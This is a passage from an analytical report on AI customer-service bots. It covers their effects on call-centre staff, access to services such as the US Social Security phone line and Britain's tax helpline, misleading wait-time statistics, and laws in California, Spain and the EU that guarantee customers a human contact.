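Suppose a worker takes 50 calls a day and one caller in ten is angry, so five callers are angry. The company then installs the bot from the earlier cost example, which keeps 60% of contacts away from staff, all of them from calm customers, and cuts its staff to match. A quarter of the remaining callers are now angry. These calls take 30% longer, so the worker takes about 38 a day. About ten of those callers are angry, twice as many as before, although no customer has become ruder. If the bot also irritates one in six of the calm customers it passes on, about 14 of the worker's callers are angry.

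The survey evidence points the same way. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports that the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call-centre workers in autumn 2025. Workers handled an average of 8.55 complaints a day before their employers introduced AI and 10.08 afterwards, an increase of 18%. About 63% had dealt with complaints caused by the AI systems, and 61% said that conditions had got worse. One worker described spending an extra hour after each shift on paperwork from calls. The sample is small, a union body collected it, and workers may misremember how many complaints they used to get. The survey covered call centres with and without AI, but Lee reports no comparison between them, so the figures can't show that AI caused the whole increase.

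*Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026) reports a similar account from Sean O'Brady, who studies call centres at McMaster University in Canada. He says companies make it harder to reach a person, and staff then have to keep telling frustrated callers to use the AI. He also says that many workers take medication and that more of them are going on stress leave, but gives no figures.

The easy calls may also have given staff a rest. In *Speaking Safety*, a survey by the Communications Workers of America (CWA) union, 76% of 245 phone and video interpreters strongly disagreed that their employer gave them enough time to recover between calls. They work for TP, formerly Teleperformance, a large outsourcing company that the union is trying to organise. Their calls were hard for reasons unrelated to chatbots, but their answers show that staff can lack time to recover when one demanding call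 follows another.

### Software that manages the staff

Call centres were stressful long before AI agents, and by 2020 they were already known for heavy electronic monitoring (Doellgast and O'Brady, *Making call center jobs better*, 2020). AI lets managers check far more of each conversation. Ameenah Salaam of the Communications Workers of America described tools that are said to assess a worker's tone of voice and speaking pace during calls and give immediate feedback. Workers find it harder to fake or skip emotional labour when software monitors every call. O'Brady adds that managers can now search AI-written transcripts for mistakes by an employee they want to dismiss, and even the best workers make some.

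OPB's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026) describes how scheduling software affected the schedules and pay of interpreters at LanguageLine Solutions, a TP company whose clients include Britain's National Health Service. There is little evidence on whether companies pay staff more when automation leaves them with harder calls.

Customers may suffer in turn. *From Managers to Employees to Customers* (2025) links the extra workload that technology creates to employees deliberately giving customers bad service, especially when those employees have to fake their feelings. An angry caller and a fed-up worker can make each other behave worse, even if neither had dehumanised anyone beforehand.

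Many workers do not see the technology itself as the problem. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 people at telecommunications call centres in Britain and Greece. The workers worried about the new systems but blamed business models, workplace culture and their managers for the trouble. This supports Pugh's view that bad settings cause much of the harm in service work, so the same software could do less harm under a different employer.

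### Relief from repetitive work

Workers can also welcome AI when it takes over tedious tasks such as resetting passwords. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) reports that 88% of agents in one study said AI had improved their experience when implemented properly. The magazine does not name the study, and limiting the question to proper implementation makes a positive answer almost certain, since workers are unlikely to think a system was implemented properly if it made their jobs worse.

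The assistance experiment led by Brynjolfsson is better evidence. Customers' messages became more positive and fewer workers quit. Customers who get good answers quickly have less to be angry about. The conversations were written chats, so angry phone calls may not become calmer by as much. The results also may not apply to substitution, which removes the easy requests that assistance leaves with staff.

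A company that prefers to replace staff with a bot could protect its remaining workers by giving them fewer calls. To keep the worker in the example at five angry callers a day, it would have to cut their daily calls from 38 to 20. Each call would then cost about $15 in staff time, and the company's average cost per contact, including the bot, would be at least $6.50, more than the $6 it paid before automating. Much of the expected saving therefore depends on workers putting up with more anger for the same pay.

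Limits on monitoring cost less. O'Brady describes a union agreement that bans managers from searching calls for keywords, and cases in Germany and Italy where managers may monitor teams but not individuals. According to O'Brady, managers there often accept the rule, partly because unhealthy work is expensive for them too.

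## Who gains access and who is shut out?

With an automated phone line, someone who works nights can get a copy of a benefit letter at any hour instead of waiting for the office to open. But an 84-year-old whose pension has stopped after a change of bank account needs a person to look at the record, and the same phone line can keep them from getting any help. Whether automation widens access therefore depends on what help each person would have had without it, and on whether it adds to human service or replaces it.

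### A chatbot that leads to a therapist

NHS Talking Therapies treats anxiety and depression in England free of charge, and people can refer themselves without seeing a doctor first. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues studied Limbic Access, a chatbot on clinics' websites that takes people through a mental health assessment and sends their answers to the clinic, where staff take over. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's summary of the same title, 14 services introduced the chatbot and 14 others carried on as before.

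The Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy* reports that referrals rose by 15% at services with the chatbot, more than twice the rise at services without it. Referrals of people from ethnic minorities rose by 29%, and referrals of nonbinary people by 179%. Few nonbinary people were referred to begin with, so a modest number of extra patients could produce that increase.

Fear of being judged probably explains part of the pattern. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, an interview study in north-west England, notes that gender-minority users of the chatbot valued not having to deal with a human. The study's bisexual and gender-minority interviewees gave similar reasons for preferring to refer themselves, with or without a chatbot, so a plain online form might bring some of the same gain.

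Habicht and all five co-authors worked for Limbic, which makes the chatbot. They also did not assign it to clinics at random, so those that bought it may have been trying to reach more people in other ways too.

In 2023, 1.8 million people were referred to NHS Talking Therapies, but only 1.2 million attended a first session and fewer than 700,000 attended a second, according to *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos*. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users*, which examined the same programme in south London under its former name, found that people from ethnic minorities were less likely than white British people to refer themselves. Most minority groups were also less likely to be assessed once referred, and less likely to start treatment after an assessment. A chatbot on the website can reduce the gap in self-referral, but not the gaps in assessment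 and treatment. If a clinic hires no more therapists, 15% more referrals will also mean a longer queue. Wigmore describes a commentary in which the nursing professor Jacqueline Sin asks for research on whether easier access leads to good treatment for everyone.

Even so, people who used the Limbic Access chatbot were joining a queue to see a human. The chatbot replaced an initial form or phone call, and more people reached the staff.

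### Hours, voices and languages

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, staffs its national phone line from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays, or 55 of the 168 hours in a week. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) lists what callers can do by automated menu at almost any time: confirm their benefits, check on a claim, replace a Medicare card or order certain forms. Without the menu, callers could do none of these things by phone for the other two thirds of the week.

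Other people find the phone call itself difficult. Mary Doherty and colleagues surveyed 507 autistic adults for a 2022 paper, and 62% had trouble making a doctor's appointment by telephone. A text chatbot spares them the call. It also suits people who stammer and many deaf people, who might otherwise need a relay operator.

A voice bot puts the same people at a disadvantage. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and a critic of the Social Security Administration's leadership, told KFF Health News (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*) that the agency's phone bot made it "near impossible" for callers who need a sign-language interpreter to get help, but she gave no figures. Accents and dialects matter too. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with Black and white Americans through speech recognition systems from five large technology companies, which on average made about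 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but callers whom a bot still misunderstands can have trouble reaching a person, because they usually have to ask for one by voice. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* reports that callers can try to get past the bot by saying "agent".

Websites and text chats shut out people who read poorly. The OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills placed 28% of American adults at or below its lowest level of literacy, and many of them would find a spoken answer easier than a web page. Replacing staff with a text bot will therefore exclude different people than replacing them with a voice bot. An employee at a counter can adapt to each person by slowing down, writing something out or pointing to a line on a form.

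There is less evidence on translation. Language models can answer in languages that few employees speak, and the Social Security Administration told AARP that it would add languages to its phone service. But a mistranslation matters more in a benefits claim than in a hotel booking, and a claimant who speaks no English would struggle to notice one.

### Britain's tax helpline

On 19 March 2024 HMRC, the British tax authority, announced that it would close its self assessment helpline for half of every year and send callers to its website. Self-employed people and some others use self assessment to file their own tax returns. According to the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *Self assessment phone line closure disappointing, but not unexpected* (2024), the line would have shut from 8 April to 30 September, and advisers would have taken only priority queries for the rest of the year. BBC's *HMRC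 drops decision to close self-assessment helpline* reports that HMRC withdrew the plan less than a day later. HMRC's chief executive, Jim Harra, said the pace of change had to match the public's appetite for dealing with tax online.

HMRC's plan rested on the same reasoning as many chatbot projects, although it did not involve an AI agent. HMRC argued that it could help more taxpayers for the same money if people with simple questions used the website. It also promised that advisers would always be available to people who were vulnerable or digitally excluded, or who had complicated affairs.

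That promise is hard to keep when the phone line is shut, because HMRC would first have to identify those people. It also did not know how many callers could manage without the line. HMRC said that about two thirds could deal with their question online, but the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (2024) had seen no evidence for the figure, and even if it was right, about a third of callers could not. HMRC had tried restricting its helplines the previous winter. According to Tax Journal, HMRC concluded in its own evaluation that it was too early to say whether callers had moved online for good.

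Some callers would have gone without help instead of moving online. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, warned that taxpayers who could not speak to a person might stop trying to get their tax right, and that errors would increase. The helpline spends nothing on a taxpayer who gives up, but another department later has to deal with the mistake or the taxpayer is penalised for it. People who could afford an accountant could still have asked one.

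### Social Security's phone bot

The US Social Security Administration went further, at a time when it was losing staff quickly. In April 2025 it put an AI bot on its national line, which greets callers and asks how it can help. Romig and O'Connor (2026), in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, count about 7,500 fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, a fall of 13%. (They work for a left-leaning think tank, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.)

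The inspector general says the bot can answer 74 frequently asked questions. That covers many callers, but not John McGing, a former employee of the agency who knew what to ask for. He called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claw back. KFF Health News reports that the bot kept giving him stock answers to other questions and that pressing keys did nothing. He reached an employee only when the bot malfunctioned.

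AARP, which represents older Americans, called the line about 25 times in late 2025 in a test it described as unscientific. The bot could not answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and it mixed up retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a payment for people with very low incomes. Kristen Dama, a lawyer who helps low-income claimants in Philadelphia, said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, but that many clients with mental health or cognitive problems still needed a trained person to help them work out what they wanted to ask. The bot also hung up on some of them after classifying their question as answered.

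When her pension stopped, Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote town on the coast of Alaska, could not reach anyone on the local or the national number, and a promised callback never came. The website then locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial. The nearest office was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's staff eventually got the problem fixed.

These cases don't show how common such failures are. Lawyers and journalists hear about cases where something went wrong, while people who got a replacement card quickly have no reason to contact them.

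### What the waiting times leave out

The Social Security Administration (2026) reports that callers to its national line waited an average of 0.6 minutes in July 2026, compared with 34 minutes in fiscal year 2024. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the average wait for all of fiscal 2026, which ended in September, was 5.6 minutes and that automation handled 40% of calls.

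In December 2025 the inspector general checked the figures for the previous fiscal year, at Warren's request. The auditors found that the figures were accurate and that service had improved. But according to their report, the agency was measuring the average time callers spend actively on hold before an employee answers. Callers facing a wait of more than five minutes can hang up and ask for a callback. The agency counts anyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes.

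In fiscal 2025, employees spoke to 9.3 million callers who had stayed on hold and 23.8 million who had asked for a callback. The published average wait was 15 minutes, but people who held waited nearly an hour, and people who chose a callback waited an average of 109 minutes. Across both groups, callers who reached an employee waited an average of a little over an hour and a half. Waiting an hour for a callback is less unpleasant than spending an hour on hold, but it is still a wait, and callers have to be free to answer when the phone rings.

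About 25 million calls do not appear in any of these averages because nobody helped the caller. Some people hung up, some got a recorded message telling them to try later, and some missed the callback. The agency also cancels callbacks that its staff have not made by the end of the day.

The 0.6-minute figure for July 2026 may mean that nearly everyone now gets through at once, or that many callers accept a callback and are counted as waiting zero minutes. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that the agency removed callback waits from its public figures in the summer of 2025, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

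The bot's share of the improvement is uncertain too. Average waits had already fallen to 12 minutes in September 2024, after the agency installed a new phone system. They rose to 30 minutes in January 2025, then fell for two months before the bot launched in April. A later drop, from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, came when about 1,000 employees a day moved from local offices to the phones.

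### Better figures and fewer people helped

A phone line's statistics can improve while it solves fewer problems. In an invented example, 1,000 people call a public office, each with a problem. Employees answer 700 of the calls after a 30-minute wait and solve 600 of the problems. The 300 callers who aren't answered hang up.

The office then cuts staff and has a bot answer calls first. The bot handles 500 of the first 1,000 calls but solves only 200 of those problems. Of the 300 people it doesn't help, half ring again and get the same answer, and half give up. Of the 500 who insist on an employee, 300 reach one after five minutes, and 250 of those get their problem solved.

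| | Staff only | Bot answers first |
|---|---|---|
| People with a problem | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Calls | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Calls counted as served | 700 (70%) | 950 (83%) |
| Average wait for those who reach an employee | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| People whose problem is solved | 600 | 450 |

Every figure that the office would normally publish has improved. The repeat calls even help, since the bot serves the same person twice.

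The Social Security Administration's call counts may overstate how many people it served. The inspector general reports that the agency served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, 65% more than the year before. For part of that year, however, until it corrected its method in April 2025, the agency counted each answer its automated system gave, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and an office address could count as two. Its automated total averaged 3.5 million a month from October to April and 2.0 million from May to September. The new method accounts for only part of that drop, because a change in the law had brought a surge of calls early in the year.

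The agency also has little idea how often the automated system solves callers' problems. In its survey after calls, 87% of respondents said their issue was resolved on the first contact, but only callers who speak to an employee get the survey.

Still, the Social Security Administration's record is better than the hypothetical office's. Its figures for October to April of fiscal 2024, before the bot, can be compared with those for the same months of fiscal 2026, after it, when the number of calls was almost identical. The fourth row is calculated by subtraction.

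| October to April, in millions | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the national line | 48.2 | 48.3 | 0% |
| Callers served by employees | 16.3 | 22.9 | +40% |
| Callers served by automation | 6.7 | 13.2 | +95% |
| Calls that ended without either | 25.2 | 12.2 | −51% |
| Callers served by employees at local offices | 14.7 | 11.8 | −20% |
| Visitors to local offices | 18.6 | 16.9 | −9% |

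Calls that nobody dealt with fell by half, and employees contributed as much to the improvement as automation did. Some of the extra help on the national line meant less help at local offices, where employees took about 3 million fewer calls. But across both, a smaller workforce answered 12% more calls.

Reaching an employee does not guarantee an answer either. Calls to a local office may now go to another office with free staff, and WBHM's *Your call to a local Social Security office may be picked up* reports that an employee there may be able to see the case but not act on it. In May 2026 the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates' *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026) asked 187 people who represent claimants about their dealings with the agency. Nearly half said they could rarely or never resolve a client's problem in one contact, and more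 than 70% needed three or more contacts on average. One in Vermont wrote that waits might be shorter but "callers are not getting help once they get through". These advocates see the hardest cases, which an FAQ bot is least able to help with, so their experience is a poor guide to that of the typical caller.

AAPD's *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* (2026) concludes that disability benefits, already hard to get, became harder to get in the first year of the changes. The report draws on interviews with 52 advocates at 32 nonprofits (Fortune, 2026), not a sample of claimants, and the interviews took place before most of the phone line's improvement. Other measures conflict. The agency took 17% less time to process a first disability claim in fiscal 2026 than two years earlier, but Romig and O'Connor found that the number of appeals waiting for a hearing rose by more than 73,000 between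 January 2025 and February 2026.

In January 2026, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *SSA Major Management and Performance Challenges in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) still listed service by phone, online and in offices among the agency's most serious challenges.

### Paying for a person

In *Human Contact Is Now a Luxury Good*, the journalist Bowles (2019) argued that replacing human service with screens divides people by income. Screens were once a mark of wealth, but they have become so cheap that schools, hospitals and restaurants use them to save on staff, while the rich pay for human teachers, carers and waiters. Bowles wrote about Bill Langlois, a 68-year-old retired machine operator who lived in low-income housing in Massachusetts. Lonely while his wife was out, he talked all day to Sox, a cartoon cat on a tablet. He did not see himself as a victim, and cried with happiness when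 he described Sox.

The rich bought other people's time long before AI, including that of private tutors and tailors, and more than a million people in Britain worked as domestic servants in 1911. Personal service in groceries became a luxury when shops such as Piggly Wiggly had customers collect their own goods from the shelves, but poorer shoppers gained because food got cheaper. Baumol's cost disease predicts that any work that takes up a person's time will become a luxury, with or without AI.

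This reply is right about private attention, but shoppers at a self-service grocer got lower prices and could go to a shop with clerks instead, whereas a benefits claimant gets no discount for talking to a bot and has no other agency to try. Bowles's claim is most worrying where everyone used to get a person at no charge and now only those who can hire help do. HMRC's closure would have had this effect, because taxpayers who had no accountant would have had to manage alone from April to September.

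Few organisations publish data on which customers reach a person, and the Social Security Administration does not break down its calls by income. Its totals are some evidence against Bowles's prediction. Employees handled about 47% of calls to the national line in the seven months to April 2026, up from 34% two years earlier. Access to someone who can solve a difficult case seems less equal. More than half of the advocates in the May 2026 survey had contacted the agency more than 20 times in six weeks. Few claimants have the time or health to do that themselves, though those with a lawyer have someone to do it for them. Jen Burdick, a lawyer at the same Philadelphia legal aid group as Dama, told WBHM that she worried most about people without a lawyer.

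Burdick's group helps for free, so money is not always what these claimants need. But there are far too few such lawyers to help everyone whose question falls outside the 74, and Taylor's senator cannot call the agency for every pensioner in Alaska.

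## Should the law guarantee a person?

Dolores Taylor, the pensioner in Alaska, got her problem fixed because a senator's staff took it up. People without such help could insist on speaking to an employee if the law gave them that right. California and Spain have passed such laws since late 2025, and the European Commission has proposed one. All three concern companies rather than public agencies, so none would stop a pension office from putting a bot between people like Taylor and its staff.

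### From care robots to help lines

*Human Rights in the Robot Age*, a 2017 report by the Dutch Rathenau Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, proposed a right to meaningful human contact. The institute wrote it for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights body, and was concerned partly that care robots could leave older people with less human company. That April the Assembly adopted a narrower version in Recommendation 2102, which says that older and disabled people receiving care should be able to choose contact with a human being rather than a robot. The recommendation does not bind governments and sets no deadline or penalty.

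A right to *meaningful* contact would be hard to enforce in any case. A court can check phone records to see whether an employee answered within 15 minutes, but not whether the caller felt recognized. Later laws require only access to an employee, which helps customers who can't get past a bot but doesn't guarantee the recognition that Pugh and Sparrow have in mind.

| Rule | Who must comply | What triggers it | Time limit | Enforcement |
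|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609 | Companies with over $500 million in annual US revenue | A customer asks for a person during business hours | Good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Public prosecutors; up to $5,000 for a first violation, $10,000 for each later one |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 (compliance due by 28 December 2026) | Large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms | A customer phones | 95% of calls answered within three minutes | Consumer authorities, which can impose fines |
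| EU Directive 2023/2673 (since June 2026) | Firms that sell financial services at a distance using online tools | A customer asks before signing, or in justified cases afterwards | None | National authorities |
| GDPR, Article 22 (since 2018) | Companies and public bodies | A fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects | One month to respond to a request | Data protection authorities; up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
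| EU AI Act, Article 50 (since August 2026) | Makers of chatbots | A chatbot talks to a person who may not realise what it is | Disclosure by the first exchange | National authorities; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The AI Act requires that customers be told when they are talking to a machine, but it does not give them the right to switch to a person. The experiment with loan calls showed that disclosure can reduce a company's sales, and disclosure alone gives the customer no other way to get help.

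### California's 15 minutes

California's law grew out of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's attempt to fill a basic prescription by phone. GovTech reports that he waited hours on the line, then went to the pharmacy instead. In January, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced a bill requiring large companies to provide a live representative, by phone or online chat, within five minutes of a request. According to Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots*, the bill also capped total time on hold at ten minutes. Companies would have had to keep a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach anyone.

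Legislators weakened AB 1609 in stages. In later drafts they raised the limit to 15 minutes and dropped the complaints process. By mid-April, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, companies only had to make a good-faith effort to meet the limit, though they still had to estimate the wait and let customers choose between waiting and making an appointment. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026 requires neither the estimate nor the choice. A company can either connect the customer within 15 minutes or set a time within one business day for an employee to get in touch. Someone who asks on a Friday afternoon may therefore have to wait until Monday.

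AB 1609 as enacted is closer to a planning standard than to the 15-minute rule that Lee (2026) describes in *Customer Service Wait Times*. A company passes the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" meant to achieve compliance, so one that staffs its lines sensibly and still misses the limit on a busy day has probably not broken the law.

Some of its other provisions are stricter. Companies may not pass a chatbot off as a human. Customers must be able to ask for a person in ordinary words or through a menu, and the 15 minutes run from that request. At a company with Rho-Bank's fourth-request rule, the 15 minutes would already be running while the customer repeated the request. After the customer reaches an employee, the company must also try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and all waits together under an hour.

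The law has broad exemptions. It does not cover hospitals' appointments, billing or insurance approvals, or the agencies that keep credit records, although an error in those records can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage. Telephone and water companies that comply with certain state utility rules are also exempt, as are services with a free option. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and pharmacies may instead return a call within one business hour. A company with no phone line on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to open one, as long as customers can reach an employee promptly some other way.

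Only public prosecutors can sue, and the law does not specify whether each ignored customer counts as a separate violation. If each does, a company that ignores 1,000 requests could owe up to $9,995,000. If all the requests together count as one violation, it could owe at most $5,000, or 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the January bill did not require companies to log or report response times, so the state would struggle to prove repeated failures. The enacted law does not require this either, but prosecutors no longer have to show a pattern of violations. Phone systems record waits automatically, and prosecutors can demand those records once they open an investigation. However, the law lacks a complaints process, which would have shown them which companies to investigate.

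California already requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. *HB3653*, a proposed Illinois law, would require any business with an automated phone or text system to offer a human at the start of the conversation.

The main federal proposal is the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025. It would require call centres to disclose where their workers are and whether they are using AI, and to transfer customers to a centre in the United States on request. In June, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

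### Spain's three minutes

Spain's Law 10/2025 sets a fixed target instead of a good-faith test. Companies must answer 95% of calls within three minutes and are barred from offering only automated service. They must also resolve complaints within 15 working days, so customers are entitled to an answer as well as a conversation.

Officials can check a percentage more easily than a company's good faith. But a company that gets a million calls a year could leave 50,000 people waiting an hour each and still meet the target. Any such target must also specify whether the wait ends when a person answers or when a machine does. These definitions matter a great deal. In its published waits, the US Social Security Administration counted callers who accepted a callback as having waited zero minutes.

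### The European Union's separate rights

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to the widest range of organisations. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. If a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own account and contest it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

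Article 22 also covers public bodies, so it is relevant when one refuses someone a benefit. However, it doesn't help a customer when a company's bot keeps repeating that a refund is on its way, because the company has not made a decision that the customer can contest.

Other rights cover particular industries. Freshfields, a law firm, points to human intervention rules in three laws. Directive 2023/2673 lets someone taking out insurance or a pension online ask to speak to a person in the language of the contract information. The Consumer Credit Directive lets a borrower ask for a person after an automated credit check. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces, social networks and similar services to give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools.

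The Consumer Rights Directive requires most other businesses to provide contact details that let customers reach them quickly and communicate efficiently. Two commentaries disagree on whether a chatbot is enough. *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, on the blog of the software vendor Unless, says that according to the Court of Justice a chatbot can be enough if it meets that standard. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, says that a chatbot cannot be the only channel because companies must also provide traditional ones.

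The disagreement probably comes from a change in the law. In 2019 the court ruled in a case about Amazon that a company need not offer a phone number if other means, such as online chat, were quick and efficient. The EU later amended the directive, and since May 2022 companies have had to give a phone number and an email address. But the directive does not require a person to answer the phone, so a company could use an AI agent.

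The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that a new law would duplicate existing ones, because EU law already guarantees human oversight of automation. That is broadly true of loan refusals and other serious decisions, but not of ordinary customer service. According to Inside Privacy, the European Commission's review of consumer law identified the lack of a right to human contact across all sectors as a gap.

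The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports that it would give consumers the right to communicate with a human in customer service. The article's summary of the accompanying simplification directive mentions simpler information rules for repeat purchases in apps and clearer rules on cancelling digital media subscriptions, but no right to human contact.

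The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is a regulation, so it would apply directly in all 27 EU countries. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), breaching any of its new obligations would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large-scale cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply a year after they come into force, so the right is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028. How much it helps customers will depend on how quickly companies must respond and which contacts it covers, and negotiators could change both.

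### Deadlines, prices and better bots

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, which sponsored AB 1609, told the Assembly committee that bots trap people in loops of scripted answers, and that failing to get through can put their health, jobs and basic needs at risk. The union also said the technology could displace workers, so it has jobs to protect as well as customers. The advocacy group TechEquity supported the bill too.

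Few people test a company's complaints line before they buy from it. Many find out how hard it is to reach a person only when something has gone wrong, and by then the company has their money. This weakens the argument that a law is unnecessary because companies with bad service will lose customers.

The strongest objections to AB 1609 concerned time limits. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that rigid limits could make employees put speed before care (CalChamber, 2026). The risk is real in an industry that already times its workers, but the limits apply to waiting, not to the length of conversations. A company can meet them either by hiring more people or by rushing the ones it has.

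The Reason Foundation argued that a five-minute limit does not account for how much demand varies. If 12 employees each handle ten calls an hour and a storm raises the number of calls to 150 an hour, the queue grows by 30 callers an hour. The staff clear two callers a minute, so the wait for a new caller reaches five minutes after only 20 minutes, and 15 minutes after an hour. To keep waits below five minutes, the company would have to find three extra employees almost at once or pay them to stand by all year. A 15-minute limit gives it an hour to react, and if it can offer appointments instead, a surge need not put it in breach. The amendments largely meet this objection, but they leave some customers waiting a day.

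InternetWorks, a group representing online companies, told the Senate committee that the bill would raise prices or reduce services and discourage firms from using helpful AI. It feared that a company offering a chatbot to a few users would have to provide human support to everyone, including users of free services. The enacted law avoids most of these problems. It covers large companies whether or not they have a chatbot, so removing one doesn't exempt them, and it excludes services with a free option.

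The effect on prices depends on how many more people ask for an employee. In the earlier cost example, a company whose bot resolves 40% of the contacts it keeps from staff pays $5.35 per contact, down from $6, partly because a fifth of the customers the bot fails give up. If the law let all of those customers reach an employee, the cost would rise by 43 cents to $5.78. Customers in the example lose time worth $1.80 per contact, so even if the company passed on the whole increase in its prices, customers as a group would gain if the right saved them more than about a quarter of that time.

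Some customers would also bypass a bot that could have helped them. If more than about 15% of the customers it could have helped did so, the company would spend more than it did before installing the bot. With a bot that resolves 70% of the contacts it keeps, the right adds only 22 cents, and the company would still save money unless more than half of the customers the bot could have helped bypassed it. So the right costs a company much less when its bot is good, which gives the company a reason to improve it.

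Customers' AI agents could raise the cost further. An agent that phones companies for a customer could ask for an employee every time, because it loses almost nothing by waiting on hold. AB 1609 defines a customer as a natural person living in California and does not mention agents. The Digital Fairness Act, as Legal 500 describes it, would treat an agent that buys for a consumer as acting for that consumer. If the same principle applied to help lines, companies might have to pay employees to answer calls from agents.

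### A person with no power to help

AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support as an employee, contractor or representative. The agent does not need the power to issue a refund, correct a record or reverse a decision. A company could therefore comply by connecting the customer to a contractor who reads out the same refusal the bot gave.

This would suit a company that wants customers to give up, as in the model by Dukes and Zhu. A bot followed by an employee with no authority would give customers two stages to get through instead of one. AB 1609 aims to keep total time in queues below an hour, including queues for a more senior employee, but it does not require the last employee a customer reaches to be able to solve the problem.

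Guidelines on the GDPR offer a better model. Europe's data protection authorities advise that whoever reviews an automated decision must have the authority and ability to change it. A customer service law could similarly require companies to transfer customers, on request, to someone who can grant the remedy they want. This would cost more, because employees with authority need training and their mistakes are more expensive, but it would come closer to satisfying the argument from answerability.

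The same argument suggests concentrating human service on serious decisions. A company that connects every caller asking about delivery times to a senior employee will have fewer senior employees available for a customer whose account it has closed. The new laws use company size and industry to decide who must comply, and both are weak guides to how serious a problem is. California's law covers a large shoe retailer but not a hospital's billing office or a benefits agency.

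### Rights to an answer, to compensation and to information

Many people who dispute a charge don't want to talk to anyone if they can get the right answer without doing so. The law could require companies to provide that answer and let them decide whether it comes from a person or an AI. American credit card rules already work this way. If a customer disputes a charge in writing within 60 days of the bill, the card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles, and never more than 90 days. Meanwhile, the customer need not pay the disputed amount. These rules apply whether an employee or an AI agent investigates.

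This approach becomes more attractive as AI improves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI could do everything a company's support agents could, without mistakes. His claim was premature, since the best model still completes only about half of the simulated bank's tasks. But if AI does become that capable for most requests, a right to a person will mainly serve people who value human contact for its own sake. AB 1609 sets no date for reviewing whether its rules are still useful.

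Deadlines for an answer work well when the law can define the problem in advance, as with a disputed charge, which has an amount, a date and a limited set of outcomes. John McGing's question about preventing Social Security overpayments does not fit that pattern, so a deadline for settling disputes would not have helped him. People who need help working out what to ask, like many of Kristen Dama's clients in Philadelphia, are the most dependent on human service.

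A second alternative is to make companies pay for errors, as the Canadian tribunal did in the Air Canada case. AB 1609 leaves such claims intact, because its duties add to those under other laws, but it doesn't let customers sue for being unable to reach a person. Liability for errors does little for someone who got no answer, since there is no false statement to sue over. Where each loss is small, group claims or a fixed minimum payment for each breach would make liability a stronger deterrent.

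Governments could also require companies to publish how many problems they solve. This would supply some of the evidence that the Reason Foundation found missing from the California bill. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, already publishes the number of complaints it receives about each larger firm and the share it decides in the customer's favour. A bank that wrongly refuses many refunds therefore looks bad whether bots or employees made the decisions.

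A published resolution rate would need a strict definition, or companies would publish their containment rate and call it a resolution rate. The rate should count repeat contacts as failures and include people who hung up before getting an answer, whom the Social Security Administration's post-call survey leaves out. An independent auditor would have to check the figures, perhaps by phoning a random sample of customers.

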